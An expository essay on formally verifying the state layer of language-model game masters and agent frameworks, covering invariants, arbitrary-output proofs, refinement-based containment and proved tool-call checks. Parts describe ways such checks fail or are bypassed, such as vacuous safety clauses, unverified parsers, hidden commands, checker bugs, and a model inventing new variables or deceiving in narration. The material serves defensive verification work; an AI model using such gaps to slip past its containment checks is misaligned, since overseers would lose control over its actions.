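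A designer who needs the game to end could use the solver as a backup. If the game hasn't been won after 100 turns, code can stop calling the model and play the solver's moves instead. The solver works from every valid state, so the game ends within another 18 actions. The drawback is that the model no longer controls the characters at the end.

The claim about a winning path also changes meaning if different players control the characters. Suppose a person plays Bob and a language model plays Alice. A winning path still exists, but it may require Alice to hand over the blue key, and the model might never do so, like the character in *IVIE* who never handed over an item. To guarantee that Bob can win whatever Alice does, a designer would have to prove a stronger property, with the solver controlling only Bob.

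All of this depends on the model acting through the verified code. Xen warns that the finished game must change the state with the same function the proof uses, or the developer would "verify and ship two different games". The proof must also cover every action the interface can produce. Xen thinks this is probably the biggest challenge in a real game, and solved it in the mansion by having the game list its own legal actions. In a hybrid simulator, the interface includes a language model, so the code must handle any output the model might produce.

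### Commercial games and their scripts

Xen designed the mansion to be easy to verify. In *Solving Interactive Fiction Games via Partial Evaluation and Bounded Model Checking*, Lester (2020) tried CBMC on Scott Adams's text adventures from around 1980, which were not designed for verification. They included *Adventureland* (1978), the first text adventure for a microcomputer, and *Adventureland Sampler* (1979), a cheaper, shortened version.

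Lester wanted to find a winning sequence of commands, which is easier than proving that there are no dead ends. Lester added a false claim to the code, that the game can never end, and had CBMC look for a counterexample. Any counterexample is a list of commands that ends the game, and a person then checks whether it ends in victory or death. Lester also replaced typed input by letting CBMC choose any verb and noun from the game's vocabulary on each turn. The same substitution also works for a language model's output.

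Lester first removed everything that didn't affect the state, such as the code that prints room descriptions. CBMC was still far too slow, taking about an hour to process a single turn of the Sampler.

The main cause was the games' scripting language. Scott Adams's games share one engine, and each game supplies a data file with its rooms, items and scripted events. A script line might mean "if the player opens the door here and has the key, replace the locked door with an open one". The engine interprets these lines with a general routine that handles about 20 kinds of condition and 40 kinds of action. Each line has up to five conditions and four actions.

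The script never changes during a game, so each line always takes the same path through the routine. CBMC didn't detect this, so for every line, on every turn, it analyzed every kind of condition and action the routine could handle.

Lester solved this with *partial evaluation*, which means running in advance the parts of a program whose inputs are already known. A compiler found the branch each line of the script would take, deleted the others and turned the script into ordinary C code. For *Adventureland*, this code was about 8,000 lines long, compared with 493,000 without the deletions.

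| Game | Items | Scripted actions | Rooms | Winning moves found | CBMC time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 3 seconds |
| Tutorial 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 14 | 25 seconds |
| Tutorial 5 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 14 | 93 seconds |
| *Adventureland Sampler*, cut down | 32 | 100 | 18 | 23 | 5.5 hours |
| *Adventureland* | 66 | 170 | 34 | none | not solved |

The tutorials are small modern games for the same engine. Lester had to shrink the Sampler by deleting placeholders left over from the full game, and even then it used nearly all of a 16-gigabyte laptop's memory. As far as Lester knew, this was the first time anyone had solved a commercial game by applying a program model checker to its code.

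The solution CBMC finds for Tutorial 5 is shorter than a person's would normally be. The game has dark rooms where the player needs a lamp to see anything, but CBMC has access to the game state, so its solution passes through them without one. A winning path can therefore exist in the code even when no sensible player would find it from the text.

These results don't prove that anything is unreachable. Lester's searches stopped after a fixed number of moves, and a bad event could happen on a later move. Lester also fixed the sequence of random numbers so that the solutions would work when replayed in a real game. This is fine for finding one way to win, but a safety proof has to cover every random outcome.

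The same difficulty could easily affect hybrid simulators, because many of them also use a general engine with rules in data files. Lester is optimistic that partial evaluation will work for other scripting languages, but the Scott Adams language is little more than a list of "if" statements, and scripts with loops may be harder. A designer who wants proofs would do better to write the rules as plain functions, or translate them into plain functions before checking them.

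Other tools had mixed success with the same games. Érdi (2020), in *An Adventure in Symbolic Execution*, wrote an engine that treats the player's commands as unknowns in an equation. It solved Tutorial 4 in three and a half minutes. Instead of solving for the commands, Lester (2020), in *ScAmPER*, ran the game engine on huge numbers of command sequences, prioritizing states where something new had happened. On five full Scott Adams games, this triggered between 54% and 84% of the scripted actions in under four minutes per game. This is useful for testing, but the search does not show whether the remaining actions are impossible or just hard to find.

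### Rules that use up facts

Writing the world in a language designed for reasoning about change also makes proofs easier. *Ceptre* (Martens, 2015) presents such a language for games and simulated societies, based on *linear logic*. Using a fact in linear logic consumes it, so it can't be reused as it could be in ordinary logic. A rule written *A* -o *B* replaces the facts in *A* with the facts in *B* in the state.

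In Ceptre, the clinic could start with ten *tablet* facts, two *slot* facts for today's allowance, and one fact for the key. Dispense would be a single rule:

`dispense : $key nurse * tablet * slot -o given * used.`

The star means "and", and the dollar sign marks a fact that the rule needs but doesn't use up. The rule takes one tablet and one slot and produces one *given* and one *used*. A second rule, *used* -o *slot*, runs at the start of each day until no *used* facts remain. (Ceptre has *stages* for this, groups of rules that run until none of them applies.)

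The cabinet count now can't go below zero, because the rule can't apply without a tablet to remove. The other invariants can be read directly from the rules. Dispense replaces a tablet with a *given* fact, so the total of the two stays at 10. Both rules exchange slots and *used* facts one for one, so their total stays at 2 and the patient can't get a third dose.

Everything that a rule changes appears in the rule, so we can check an invariant by reading one rule at a time. The rules are also the program that runs, so there is no separate model that could differ from the game. In Martens's example, a world based on *Romeo and Juliet*, the murder rule removes the victim's location and marks the victim as dead. This preserves the invariant that every character is either in exactly one place or dead. If an author added a dollar sign to the victim's location, the rule would keep the location,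 and the victim would be both dead and in the room. Checking that one rule would reveal the mistake.

Describing all the legal states in a formula can be awkward. Martens (2013), in *Thesis Proposal*, suggested writing a second set of rules that generates them. An invariant then holds if these rules can generate the starting state and no game rule leads from a generated state to one they can't generate. For the clinic, the generating rules would make ten items that are each *tablet* or *given*, two that are each *slot* or *used*, and one key-holder. This produces the same 66 states as the formula.

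In 2015, Ceptre did not check invariants automatically, although Martens was working on several algorithms for this. Ceptre rules can contain variables, such as "any character *C* in any location *L*", which makes proof search undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question about what the rules allow. If the rules have no variables, an algorithm can always decide whether a program satisfies a certain class of "flat" invariants, according to *Programming Interactive Worlds with Linear Logic* (2015), the slides from Martens's thesis defence. A world with a fixed cast and map can avoid variables by having a separate copy of each rule for every combination of characters and locations, but this requires many more rules.

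At least one widely applicable text-game engine, *TextWorld* (2018), works this way. *TextWorld* is a framework for training and testing AI agents on text games. It defines its state changes in linear logic and cites Ceptre as part of the inspiration. A working engine therefore already has the main components needed for this kind of proof.

### How far the proofs scale

The usual obstacle is *state explosion*, in which the number of states grows far faster than the world. With *r* rooms and *i* movable items, there are *rⁱ* possible arrangements. If every item in *Adventureland* could be in any room, there would be 34⁶⁶ arrangements, or about 10¹⁰¹. Adding a key to Xen's mansion would multiply the number of states by 4 and, by Miller's estimate, the matrix calculation time by 64.

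Reuter, Göbel and Steinmetz (2015) ran into this problem with real games in *Detecting structural errors in scene-based Multiplayer Games using automatically generated Petri Nets*. Their tool translates a game into a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens move between places, and then checks whether an ending is reachable from every state. The tool could not finish checking a two-player adventure with 13 rooms and about 15 minutes of play within the 15-minute time limit. Without one puzzle, in which players connect four wires to four sockets, the check took 44 seconds, and checking that puzzle alone took 4 seconds.

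Checking a game in pieces is much faster, but valid only if the pieces don't affect each other. Reuter and colleagues describe a game in which one player picks up a key early on and later jumps into a pit. The only ladder is in a closet that the key opens, so the player is stuck. A check of the pit alone could miss this problem by starting from a state in which somebody has the ladder.

The size of a game's Petri net alone is a poor guide to how long the game takes to check. Two of the games had nets of similar size, but one took 4 seconds to check and the other took 44 because it gave players more freedom in what to do next. A hybrid simulator usually gives participants as much freedom as possible, so it is likely to be hard to check with any method that explores the states.

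Leaving out irrelevant actions also reduces the work. Verbrugge and Zhang (2008), in *Dataflow Analysis of Computer Game Narratives*, report that earlier methods needed hours or days for very small stories. They sped up the search by orders of magnitude, partly by keeping only the actions that could help the player win. The same selection could invalidate a safety proof, because an action that is useless for winning may still cause harm. The designer would instead have to start from the bad event and keep every action that could contribute to it.

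Inductive invariants avoid much of the state explosion because we never list the states. If the clinic's cabinet held a million tablets, there would be 6 million reachable states, but the proof would still need only the same three checks. The work grows with the number and complexity of the operations, and somebody has to find the invariant first.

Worlds like the Ceptre clinic, where rules only add and remove a fixed number of tokens, are called *vector addition systems*. Leroux proves in *The General Vector Addition System Reachability Problem by Presburger Inductive Invariants* that whenever a state in such a system is unreachable, some inductive invariant excludes it, and that this invariant needs only addition and comparison of whole numbers. Finding the invariant can be extraordinarily hard. According to *Flattability of Priority Vector Addition Systems*, deciding whether a state is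 reachable is Ackermann-complete, which means that the worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. That bound describes the hardest possible rules, though, and the clinic's invariants took only a few lines.

Industrial users of CBMC handle large codebases by proving small pieces of code separately. Amazon Web Services runs "unit proofs" automatically on every code change, according to an interview published by ETAPS (2025), a group of software conferences. A unit proof covers all possible inputs to a function, rather than the one set of inputs that a unit test tries. This approach suits the symbolic layer of a simulator because each operation can be a short function with its own proof that it preserves the invariant. When a designer adds an operation, only that operation needs a new proof, as long as the invariant and the other operations stay the same.

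## Proofs that hold whatever the language model outputs

A unit proof covers every input that a function could receive. In a hybrid simulator, some inputs come from a language model, and nobody can list in advance what the model will write. A proof can still cover those inputs by assuming nothing about the model.

### A model that may return anything

These proofs usually rely on *unconstrained output*, which verification researchers call *havoc*. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, the line `a := *` gives the variable *a* "an arbitrary but type-correct value". The checker then has to show that the rest of the program is correct for every value *a* could have, however unlikely or nonsensical.

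A programmer can treat a language model the same way in Dafny, by declaring a method with a return type but no body. Dafny takes its assumptions about the result from the method's *ensures* clause. If there is none, the default is "ensures true", which rules out nothing.

The clinic's whole game master then fits in a few lines:

```
a := *;                      // the model's choice
if a = dispense and k = nurse and d < 2 and g < 10 {
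    s, g, d := s - 1, g + 1, d + 1;
} else if a = pass_key {
    k := the other person;
} else if a = new_day {
    d := 0;
}
```

The variable *a* can be any of the three operations or *none*, which the parser returns when it can't turn the model's reply into an operation. The earlier proof of *d* ≤ 2 now needs one check for each thing the code might do.

| Value of *a* | What the code does | Why *d* ≤ 2 still holds |
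|---|---|---|
| pass the key | *k* changes | *d* stays the same |
| dispense, and every test passes | *s* falls by 1; *g* and *d* rise by 1 | *d* was below 2 |
| dispense, but a test fails | nothing | *d* stays the same |
| new day | *d* becomes 0 | 0 is at most 2 |
| none | nothing | *d* stays the same |

The rejected request and the unreadable reply are trivial cases, but the proof must include them to cover every possible output. It therefore holds even if the simulated nurse is easily persuaded, the model replies in the wrong language, or its outputs are chosen, with knowledge of the code, to get around it. It also holds when the narration is false. If the narration wrongly says that the patient got a third tablet, including that sentence in the next prompt may well change what the model outputs, but the proof already allows for any output.

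Havoc can also expose bugs that few testers would think of. Suppose the designer lets the nurse hand over several tablets at once, so the action becomes dispense(*n*), with the tests *d* + *n* ≤ 2 and *g* + *n* ≤ 10. The model's output now also sets *n*, which could be −2. If *d* is 2, this request passes both tests, the cabinet gains two tablets and *d* falls to 0, so the patient can then get two more.

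Proofs of *d* ≤ 2 and *s* + *g* = 10 would succeed despite this bug, because both statements hold throughout. The designer would find the bug only by trying to prove a property that it violates, such as that only a new day can lower *d*. Adding the test *n* ≥ 1 fixes it.

Under havoc, a model-judged condition adds little to a proof. Suppose dispense also has the model-judged test for pain. The proof has to allow for a model that always returns yes. The two-dose limit still holds, since an extra test can only cause more refusals. But the test lets us prove only that no dose leaves the cabinet unless a model has returned yes, not that the patient is in pain whenever they get a dose.

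Because these proofs assume nothing about the language model's output, they can't show anything that depends on the model being helpful, such as that the patient eventually gets a dose. A game master that refuses every request would pass all the safety proofs. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language for the permissions of AI agents, therefore checks usefulness separately. Since a policy that blocks every email also blocks the one the user wanted to send, its analysis looks for sequences of calls that complete the task as well as forbidden ones.

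### From a short specification to a working program

The clinic's code is short enough to serve as its own specification. A real game master also reads files, keeps logs and recovers from errors, which makes its safety much harder to prove directly. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) address the same problem in agent frameworks, the software that turns a language model's outputs into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool. They use *refinement*. They prove the safety property for a small abstract system, then prove that the program only does things the abstract system could also do.

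They describe both systems as *labelled transition systems*. Each has a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions the model can choose, a set of events that affect the outside world, and a set of possible steps. A step has four parts:

(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*)

In state *s*, the model chooses action *a*, which produces event *e* and leads to state *s′*. If the program refuses the action, that is also a step, but its event has no effect.

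The safety property is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) on steps. An invariant is the special case that ignores the action and the event. Rules about steps are easier to write in this form than as invariants. For example, "No dose leaves the cabinet while the patient holds the key" becomes "if *e* is a dose leaving, then *k* = nurse in *s*", without the extra variable *b* that the invariant version needed.

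For the clinic, the abstract system could keep only *k* and *d*. If the model chooses dispense, the system may do nothing. If *k* = nurse and *d* < 2, it may instead release a dose and raise *d* by 1. Suppose the working program stores the key-holder, the current day number, and a log with one line per dose, stamped with the day number, but no daily count. It refuses to dispense if the patient has the key, if the log already has two lines for today, or if the log has ten lines in total.

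To connect the two systems, we need a relation that matches abstract states to program states, and another that matches their events. Here, two states match if the same person holds the key and *d* equals the number of log lines stamped with today's number. The program refines the abstract system if three conditions hold:

- *Start.* The two starting states match.
- *Step.* Whenever two states match and the program takes a step, the abstract system can take a step with the same action and a matching event, and the resulting states match too.
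- *Safety.* If the abstract step is safe, the program's matching step is also safe.

When the program adds a line to the log, the abstract system raises *d*. When the program refuses because all ten tablets are gone, the abstract system takes its "nothing happens" option. The abstract system also permits an eleventh dose, but this is harmless because it only has to over-approximate the program.

The step condition fails when a new day starts. The program adds 1 to the day number and the abstract system sets *d* to 0, but these match only if no line in the log is already stamped with the new day's number. The program never writes such a line, but the relation doesn't yet include that fact. As with *s* ≥ 0, the solution is to strengthen the statement, here by adding that no line has a day number greater than today's.

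Moon and Varshney prove that every step of the program is safe, whatever model chooses the actions, under two assumptions. The first is that every step of the abstract system is safe, whatever sequence of actions the model chooses. The second is that the program refines the abstract system.

The proof is by induction on the steps of any run of the program. The two systems start in matching states. Whenever their states match, the step condition gives an abstract step with the same action as the program's next step, and the states match again afterwards. Repeating this for the whole run builds an abstract run with the same actions in the same order. The first assumption covers every possible sequence of actions, so each step of this abstract run is safe. By the safety condition, each step of the program is then safe too.

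The theorem covers only the events in the formal description. To apply it to the deployed system, we also need *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every outside effect the model can cause goes through the checked interface. If a second component of the clinic can edit the log, the theorem remains true, but the patient can still get a third dose.

### Verifying a small agent framework

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow program is a graph in which each node does some work and then emits an action that determines the next node. The verified interface has four kinds of action. The safety property requires that a program read files only inside a set folder, call only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps.

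Language models wrote the specifications and proofs in a seven-phase pipeline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the Dafny files and repaired proofs that failed. As one safeguard, an *information barrier* kept the model that derived the safety property from seeing the program. Otherwise, the model might write a specification that only described what the program does, and even an unsafe program would satisfy it.

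The researchers tried the pipeline on two PocketFlow programs, an agent that reads files and an agent that retrieves documents. Their four runs compared the pipeline with and without the barrier. Dafny verified every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, so almost all the effort went into writing the proofs rather than checking them.

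Every specification also had to pass three quality checks:

1. Dafny can parse and type-check it within 30 seconds.
2. The proof fails if the pipeline strips the inductive invariant down to almost nothing.
3. The proof fails if a model inserts a plausible mistake.

The second and third checks work by sabotage. If a proof still goes through after someone has broken it, the specification wasn't demanding much.

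### A safety clause about an empty list

One specification passed all three checks even though one of its safety clauses restricted nothing. The pipeline starts from a template that includes a list of tool calls and a clause requiring every listed call to use an approved tool. The document agent's sensitive step is reading documents, which it records in a separate list that the template does not include.

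With the barrier, the model recorded the documents in the tool-call list, so the clause limited which documents the agent could read, though under a misleading name. Without the barrier, the model correctly treated these as different lists and left the tool-call list empty in every state. An empty list has no unapproved items, so the clause was *vacuously true*. The proof was correct, but the safety property did not limit which documents the agent could read.

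The quality checks missed this because they alter the invariant and the proof but never test whether each safety clause applies to anything. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each clause concerns something that can occur in a reachable state.

The same thing could easily happen in the clinic. If the programmer forgot the line of code that raises *d*, *d* would stay at 0 and the proof of *d* ≤ 2 would still succeed. One precaution is to have a model checker try to prove that *d* is always 0. In a correct clinic the proof fails, and the counterexample is a run in which the patient gets a dose. Lester used the same method to find winning moves.

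The barrier helped in this case, but two programs are too few to show whether it usually does. The template fitted the file-reading agent, whose specifications with and without the barrier differed only slightly.

### What the proof takes on trust

The proof requires no trust in the model, its training or its prompts. Several other things still have to be right:

| Trusted part | How it could fail in the clinic |
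|---|---|
| The safety property | It limits doses per day, but the designer meant doses per 24 hours |
| Effect exclusivity | A restocking script edits the log directly |
| The parser and the code that passes actions to the verified program | It crashes, or labels the patient's request as the nurse's |
| The proof checker and the compiler | The checker accepts a false proof, or the compiler mistranslates correct code |
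| The language runtime, operating system and hardware | Two requests run at once, and both pass the test before either adds a line to the log |

Moon and Varshney also list the relations that match the two systems. These arguably need less trust than the other items they list, because the theorem requires only that some suitable relations exist, and its conclusion is about the program's own steps.

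The two-dose limit also holds if the parser mistakes a complaint about the knee for a request to dispense, because the proof covers every action the parser could return. The parser's mistakes matter more when the safety property depends on something outside the state, such as who made the request. We can prove that no dose is dispensed unless the action is labeled "nurse", but not that the nurse made the request.

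Moon and Varshney's guarantee applies to the Python code that Dafny generates from the verified source. When they tested this code with both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only the permitted ones. The guarantee does not cover the original PocketFlow. For the same reason, Xen warned developers not to verify one game and ship another.

Experience with other verified software suggests that any bugs are likely to be in these trusted parts. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months examining three such systems and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of code connecting the verified program to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. One of the three systems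 was IronFleet, in which Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues used the style of refinement that Moon and Varshney follow.

One of the connecting-code bugs let a client hide an extra command inside the text of an ordinary request, and the server would carry it out. A simulator that parses commands from a model's prose could easily have the same flaw. In the clinic, though, a hidden dispense command would still have to pass the three tests.

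A more recent experiment had a similar result. A programmer writing at kirancodes.me had a Claude agent spend a weekend attacking lean-zip, a compression library verified in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. More than 105 million automated tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find one in Lean's runtime and a way to disable the program through an unverified file parser.

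Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, someone published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's core checker and an independent one accepted it. Three days later, a programmer traced the result to a bug in the core checker. A clinic proof is very unlikely to hit such a bug by chance. The risk is greater when a language model writes the proof and keeps trying until the checker accepts it.

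### From agent frameworks to game masters

Moon and Varshney don't discuss simulators, so applying their theorem to a game master is an extrapolation. Most of the mapping is straightforward. The actions become the operations that characters can attempt, the framework becomes the symbolic layer, and the events become changes to the stored state. Effect exclusivity becomes the requirement that only the checked code can write to that state.

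Some existing designs are closer to supporting such proofs than others. In the Plan-Diff-Validate-Apply pipeline, only the world-agent can write to the state, which is a good start. Concordia's default components update themselves from a model's output, so there is no checked interface to verify. PAYADOR has one, and an attempted proof would have revealed the problem with its locked kitchen before anyone played. When the proof treats the model's output as arbitrary ("havoc"), the model can propose entering the kitchen without the key, and no code rejects the proposal.

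The analogy is weakest for narration. A policy can describe file reads and tool calls precisely, but code can check very little about free prose, so the theorem carries over only to the simulator's symbolic state.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design closer to a game master. Each agent sees only part of the state and proposes changes to a "meta-agent", which is ordinary code despite its name. The meta-agent computes the state a proposal would produce, checks every invariant there, and commits the change only if all of them hold. Sterling's main theorem is that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every reachable state, whatever the agents propose and in whatever order. The proof is on paper and a language model wrote most of it, but the central idea is the same short induction as in the clinic.

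In Sterling's example of why one component should decide, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase fits the budget alone, but together they total $105,000, so agents acting independently can overspend. The bug in Concordia's simultaneous engine has the same cause, since a component tests two attempts against the same old state. Sterling's meta-agent avoids this problem by testing the state that each purchase would produce.

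The clinic tests a precondition before each operation, whereas Sterling's meta-agent tests the result afterwards. Testing the result doesn't require a complete list of operations, so it is especially useful when a model writes new ones during play, as in *STORY2GAME*. A "restock the cabinet" operation would break *s* + *g* = 10, and an operation that raised *d* to 3 would break *d* ≤ 2, so the meta-agent would reject both.

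But then only the invariants can rule out bad operations, and the clinic's two invariants are too weak. An operation that takes a tablet from the cabinet but leaves *d* unchanged satisfies both, and so does one that resets *d* to 0 in the middle of the afternoon. With a fixed list, we could read the three operations and see that none of them does either of these things.

Sterling also describes a version in which a human supervisor can overrule the meta-agent. The guarantee then holds only if the supervisor's changes preserve the invariants. The same condition would apply to a simulator whose operator can edit the state by hand.

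In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how a proved check behaves in use. They placed one between customer-service agents and their tools, and proved in Lean that it allows a tool call only if the formal policy permits it. The policies for retail, airline and telecom tasks contain 45 rules in 583 lines. Like Moon and Varshney's, the guarantee holds only if every call that matters goes through the check.

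Agents running on five small Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden, state-changing calls without the check and none with it. The system stopped 1,702 calls, of which 1,613 violated the policy, 17 had malformed arguments and 72 ran into faults in the code connecting the check to the tools. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the check and 68.9% with it. When the system also returned the rule they had broken, they completed 70.9%, which is not a statistically significant drop from 72.7%. A game master could likewise give the model that plays the character the reason for a refusal.

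Some rules require the customer's confirmation, which is harder to formalize. The proof covers whether a confirmation is on record and unused. In the experiments, a separate model call decided whether the conversation amounted to a confirmation, and it was sometimes wrong. The clinic's pain test has the same limitation.

### Why the set of actions has to be narrow

Moon and Varshney point out that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow the interface is. The clinic's game master accepts four values, and we can check all of them. If the designer adds a "run this code" action that can write to the state, havoc lets the model return any program, including a single line that sets *d* to 3. The theorem still applies, but the safety property it requires is now false. We can still prove little more than that the variables have the right types.

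No algorithm would let the game master inspect each program and reject exactly the dangerous ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves this with a simple agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is dangerous exactly when the harmless program finishes, and predicting whether any given program will finish is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. If we limit the agent's memory and running time, the question becomes solvable in principle, but it is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

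For a simulator, the result is narrower than their title. It rules out any method that gives the right answer for every agent that can run arbitrary programs. It doesn't prevent us from proving that one particular game master with four actions is safe, or from using a check that refuses anything it can't analyze. Sankar and colleagues' system refuses general shell commands because it can't determine their effects, which means it also refuses harmless ones.

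A better option is to run the model's program in an environment where it can affect the state only by calling the three clinic operations. The program is then a series of attempted operations, each of which has to pass the usual tests. The proof already covers every such series, so it covers every program run this way. The designer has to trust the environment to confine the program, and needs a time limit in case the program never finishes.

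PAYADOR shows that a simulator can have a narrow set of actions without restricting what people type. The narrow set does limit the variety of consequences. The patient can flatter the nurse, threaten her or offer her a bribe, but the state won't record a payment unless the designer has written an operation for it.

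## Whether the symbolic layer alone can make a simulator safe

The proof that *d* never exceeds 2 assumes nothing about the language model, so it is tempting to conclude that a verified symbolic layer makes the whole simulator safe. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Every harm that matters has a counterpart in the state.
2. Every change of state passes through checked code.
3. Code computes every precondition from the state.
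4. The rules that run are the rules that someone verified.
5. The narration agrees with the state.

If all five premises hold and no bad state is reachable, nothing harmful can happen in the simulator, whatever the model outputs. The clinic satisfies premises 2, 3 and 4, because a single game master makes all the changes, every test compares stored values, and the list of operations is fixed. It fails premises 1 and 5. It would also fail 3 and 4 with two ordinary additions, a consent rule and actions invented by players.

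### Harms that change no variable

Suppose the patient asks what the tablet is. In one run the nurse truthfully says it is a strong painkiller, and in another she says it is a vitamin. The patient accepts the tablet both times, the code dispenses it, and *s*, *g*, *d* and *k* take the same values in both runs. Any statement about the sequence of states is therefore true of both runs or false of both, so no theorem about the state can be used to rule out the deceptive run without also ruling out the honest one.

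Moon and Varshney accept this limit. Their method leaves out truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation because these depend on what the model's words mean. Insults and dangerous medical advice also depend on meaning, and they could do real harm if a person is playing the patient.

The obvious repair is to represent the harm in the symbolic state. The designer could add an operation, report(*n*), with which the nurse states how many doses the patient has had today, and give it the precondition *n* = *d*. The nurse could then never file a false report.

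A detective game already stores some of what this would need. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (Rahmati and Zhao, 2026) describes an interrogation in which the player types questions to a suspect, Adrian Gale. The game keeps its story as a tree of clues, each flagged as true or false within the story. Gale is supposed to lie, but in a game with an honest witness, code could withhold every clue flagged as false.

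The repair covers only the claims someone thought to list. The nurse could report one dose correctly and then add that the next one is overdue. In the detective game, about 6% of Gale's replies still contained a serious error, usually something that wasn't in the written story. A designer could prevent such errors by limiting characters to listed claims, but that would mean going back to menus, as in *Slice of Life*. It is usually better to keep the free conversation and make a narrower claim, such as "the clinic never dispenses a third dose in a day" instead of "the clinic is safe".

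### State changes that bypass the checked code

A designer can satisfy premise 2 completely, but can also easily believe that a system satisfies it when it doesn't. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes a PayPal platform that generates practice conversations for customer-service agents. One model plays the customer, another plays the agent, and a third simulates tools such as a payments database. A "state manager" keeps the record of accounts and transactions.

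The platform has what its designers call an invariant. A fact may be in the state only if it was there at the start or if a tool call with write authority legally created it. This looks like the clinic's *s* + *g* = 10, but the state manager is also a language model:

*S*ₜ = LLM(*S*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the tool call and *r*ₜ is the simulated tool's response. The invariant is an instruction in the state manager's prompt, and no code checks the new state against it. The model runs at temperature 0, which makes its answers more repeatable but not more correct.

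Khedar and colleagues write that the design eliminates the main class of hallucinations "by construction", and they report an average score of 9.66 out of 10 over 49,331 conversations. A model scored the conversations on whether the agent invented tool calls, parameters or results, so the state manager could break the invariant without lowering the score. This could plausibly happen, because the models Liu and colleagues tested usually got the new state wrong when a call changed it.

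Half of the repair is easy to implement. Code can compare the state before and after each call and reject any change that follows a call without write authority, so that looking up a payment can never create one. For calls with write authority, somebody has to program what each tool may change. This makes the platform less appealing, because its users can currently add a tool by describing it in text.

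### Preconditions that a model decides

Suppose the clinic's designer adds a test to dispense that checks whether the patient has consented. No variable records consent, so a language model reads the conversation and answers yes or no. As with the pain test, the two-dose limit still holds, but the rule that nobody gets a tablet without consenting is only as reliable as the model.

Suppose the model wrongly finds consent in 1% of the cases where there is none. Over 200 independent calls of this kind, the chance of at least one error is

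1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87%. To bring the chance below 1%, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.005%, or one call in 20,000.

Real errors are rarely independent. Without an assumption about how they cluster, a 1% error rate per call means the chance of at least one error in a run of 200 calls could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. The chance is lowest if one misunderstanding causes all the errors and they fill 1% of runs, and highest if the errors are spread evenly enough for every run to contain at least one.

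Patients can also keep trying until something works, and the Call of Cthulhu tests showed that a plausible-sounding excuse makes errors much more common.

Confirming a sale in a role-playing game's shop is closely parallel to getting consent. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *State-Inference-Based Prompting for Natural Language Trading with Game NPCs*, told a model playing a merchant to ask for confirmation before completing any sale. With the simplest prompt, the merchant asked in 70 of 88 sales. With the best prompt, which made the model write down the previous stage of the conversation before replying, it asked in 86 of 88. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off, so a current model would probably do better.

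Code could have prevented the two remaining failures by storing the stage and refusing any sale that doesn't follow a request for confirmation. The model would still have to judge whether the buyer said yes, which can be hard. As Kim and colleagues point out, "That sounds good!" means interest when the merchant has just described a sword, but acceptance when the merchant has just named a price.

The best repair for the clinic is to add a variable *c*, initially false, and an operation, consent, which sets it to true. Only the patient may attempt this operation, and code identifies who is attempting it. Dispense then requires *c* to be true and resets it to false. We can now prove that each dose follows its own act of consent. However, a patient who says "yes, please" gets nothing until they also use the official phrase or button. The proof also doesn't show that the patient understood what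 they agreed to, since a patient who thinks the tablet is a vitamin can still press the button.

If the designer wants to keep consent conversational, the simulator could require two different models to classify the patient's reply as consent. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of cases, and the chance of an error in 200 calls falls to 2%. But language models often make the same mistakes, and requiring both to agree also rejects more patients who did consent. In either case, the coded limits allow at most two unwanted tablets a day and ten in total.

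### Operations that a model adds during play

Suppose the patient, refused a third tablet, decides to ask a neighbour for one. No operation covers this, so the model writes a new one, "borrow pills from a neighbour", as the models do in *STORY2GAME* and in Clerc and colleagues' Red Riding Hood story. The clinic proof covers only the original three operations, so it doesn't apply to the new one.

The repair is to check each new operation before adding it to the list. Let *I* be the inductive invariant, "*s* + *g* = 10 and *d* ≤ 2". Code looks for a state *x* that satisfies

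*I*(*x*) ∧ Pre(*x*) ∧ ¬*I*(Effect(*x*))

A counterexample is a state in which the invariant *I* holds and the new operation is allowed, but *I* fails afterwards. If there is no such state, the operation preserves the invariant. The clinic has only 66 states that satisfy *I*, so code can try the operation in all of them almost instantly. In a larger world, an automatic solver can search for a counterexample, and code can reject the operation if the solver runs out of time.

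How well this works depends on how the model writes the operation:

| What "borrow pills" does | Effect | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the neighbour's tablets in the cabinet | *s* rises by 2 | Rejected, because *s* + *g* is no longer 10 |
| Has the patient swallow one, counted as a dose | *d* rises by 1 | Rejected, because *d* can reach 3 |
| Has the patient swallow one, counted separately | A new variable, *n*, rises by 1 | Accepted, because *s*, *g* and *d* stay the same |

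In the last row, the patient can have a third tablet while every proved statement remains true. An invariant covers only the variables it mentions, so a model that can create variables can represent the harm in a new one.

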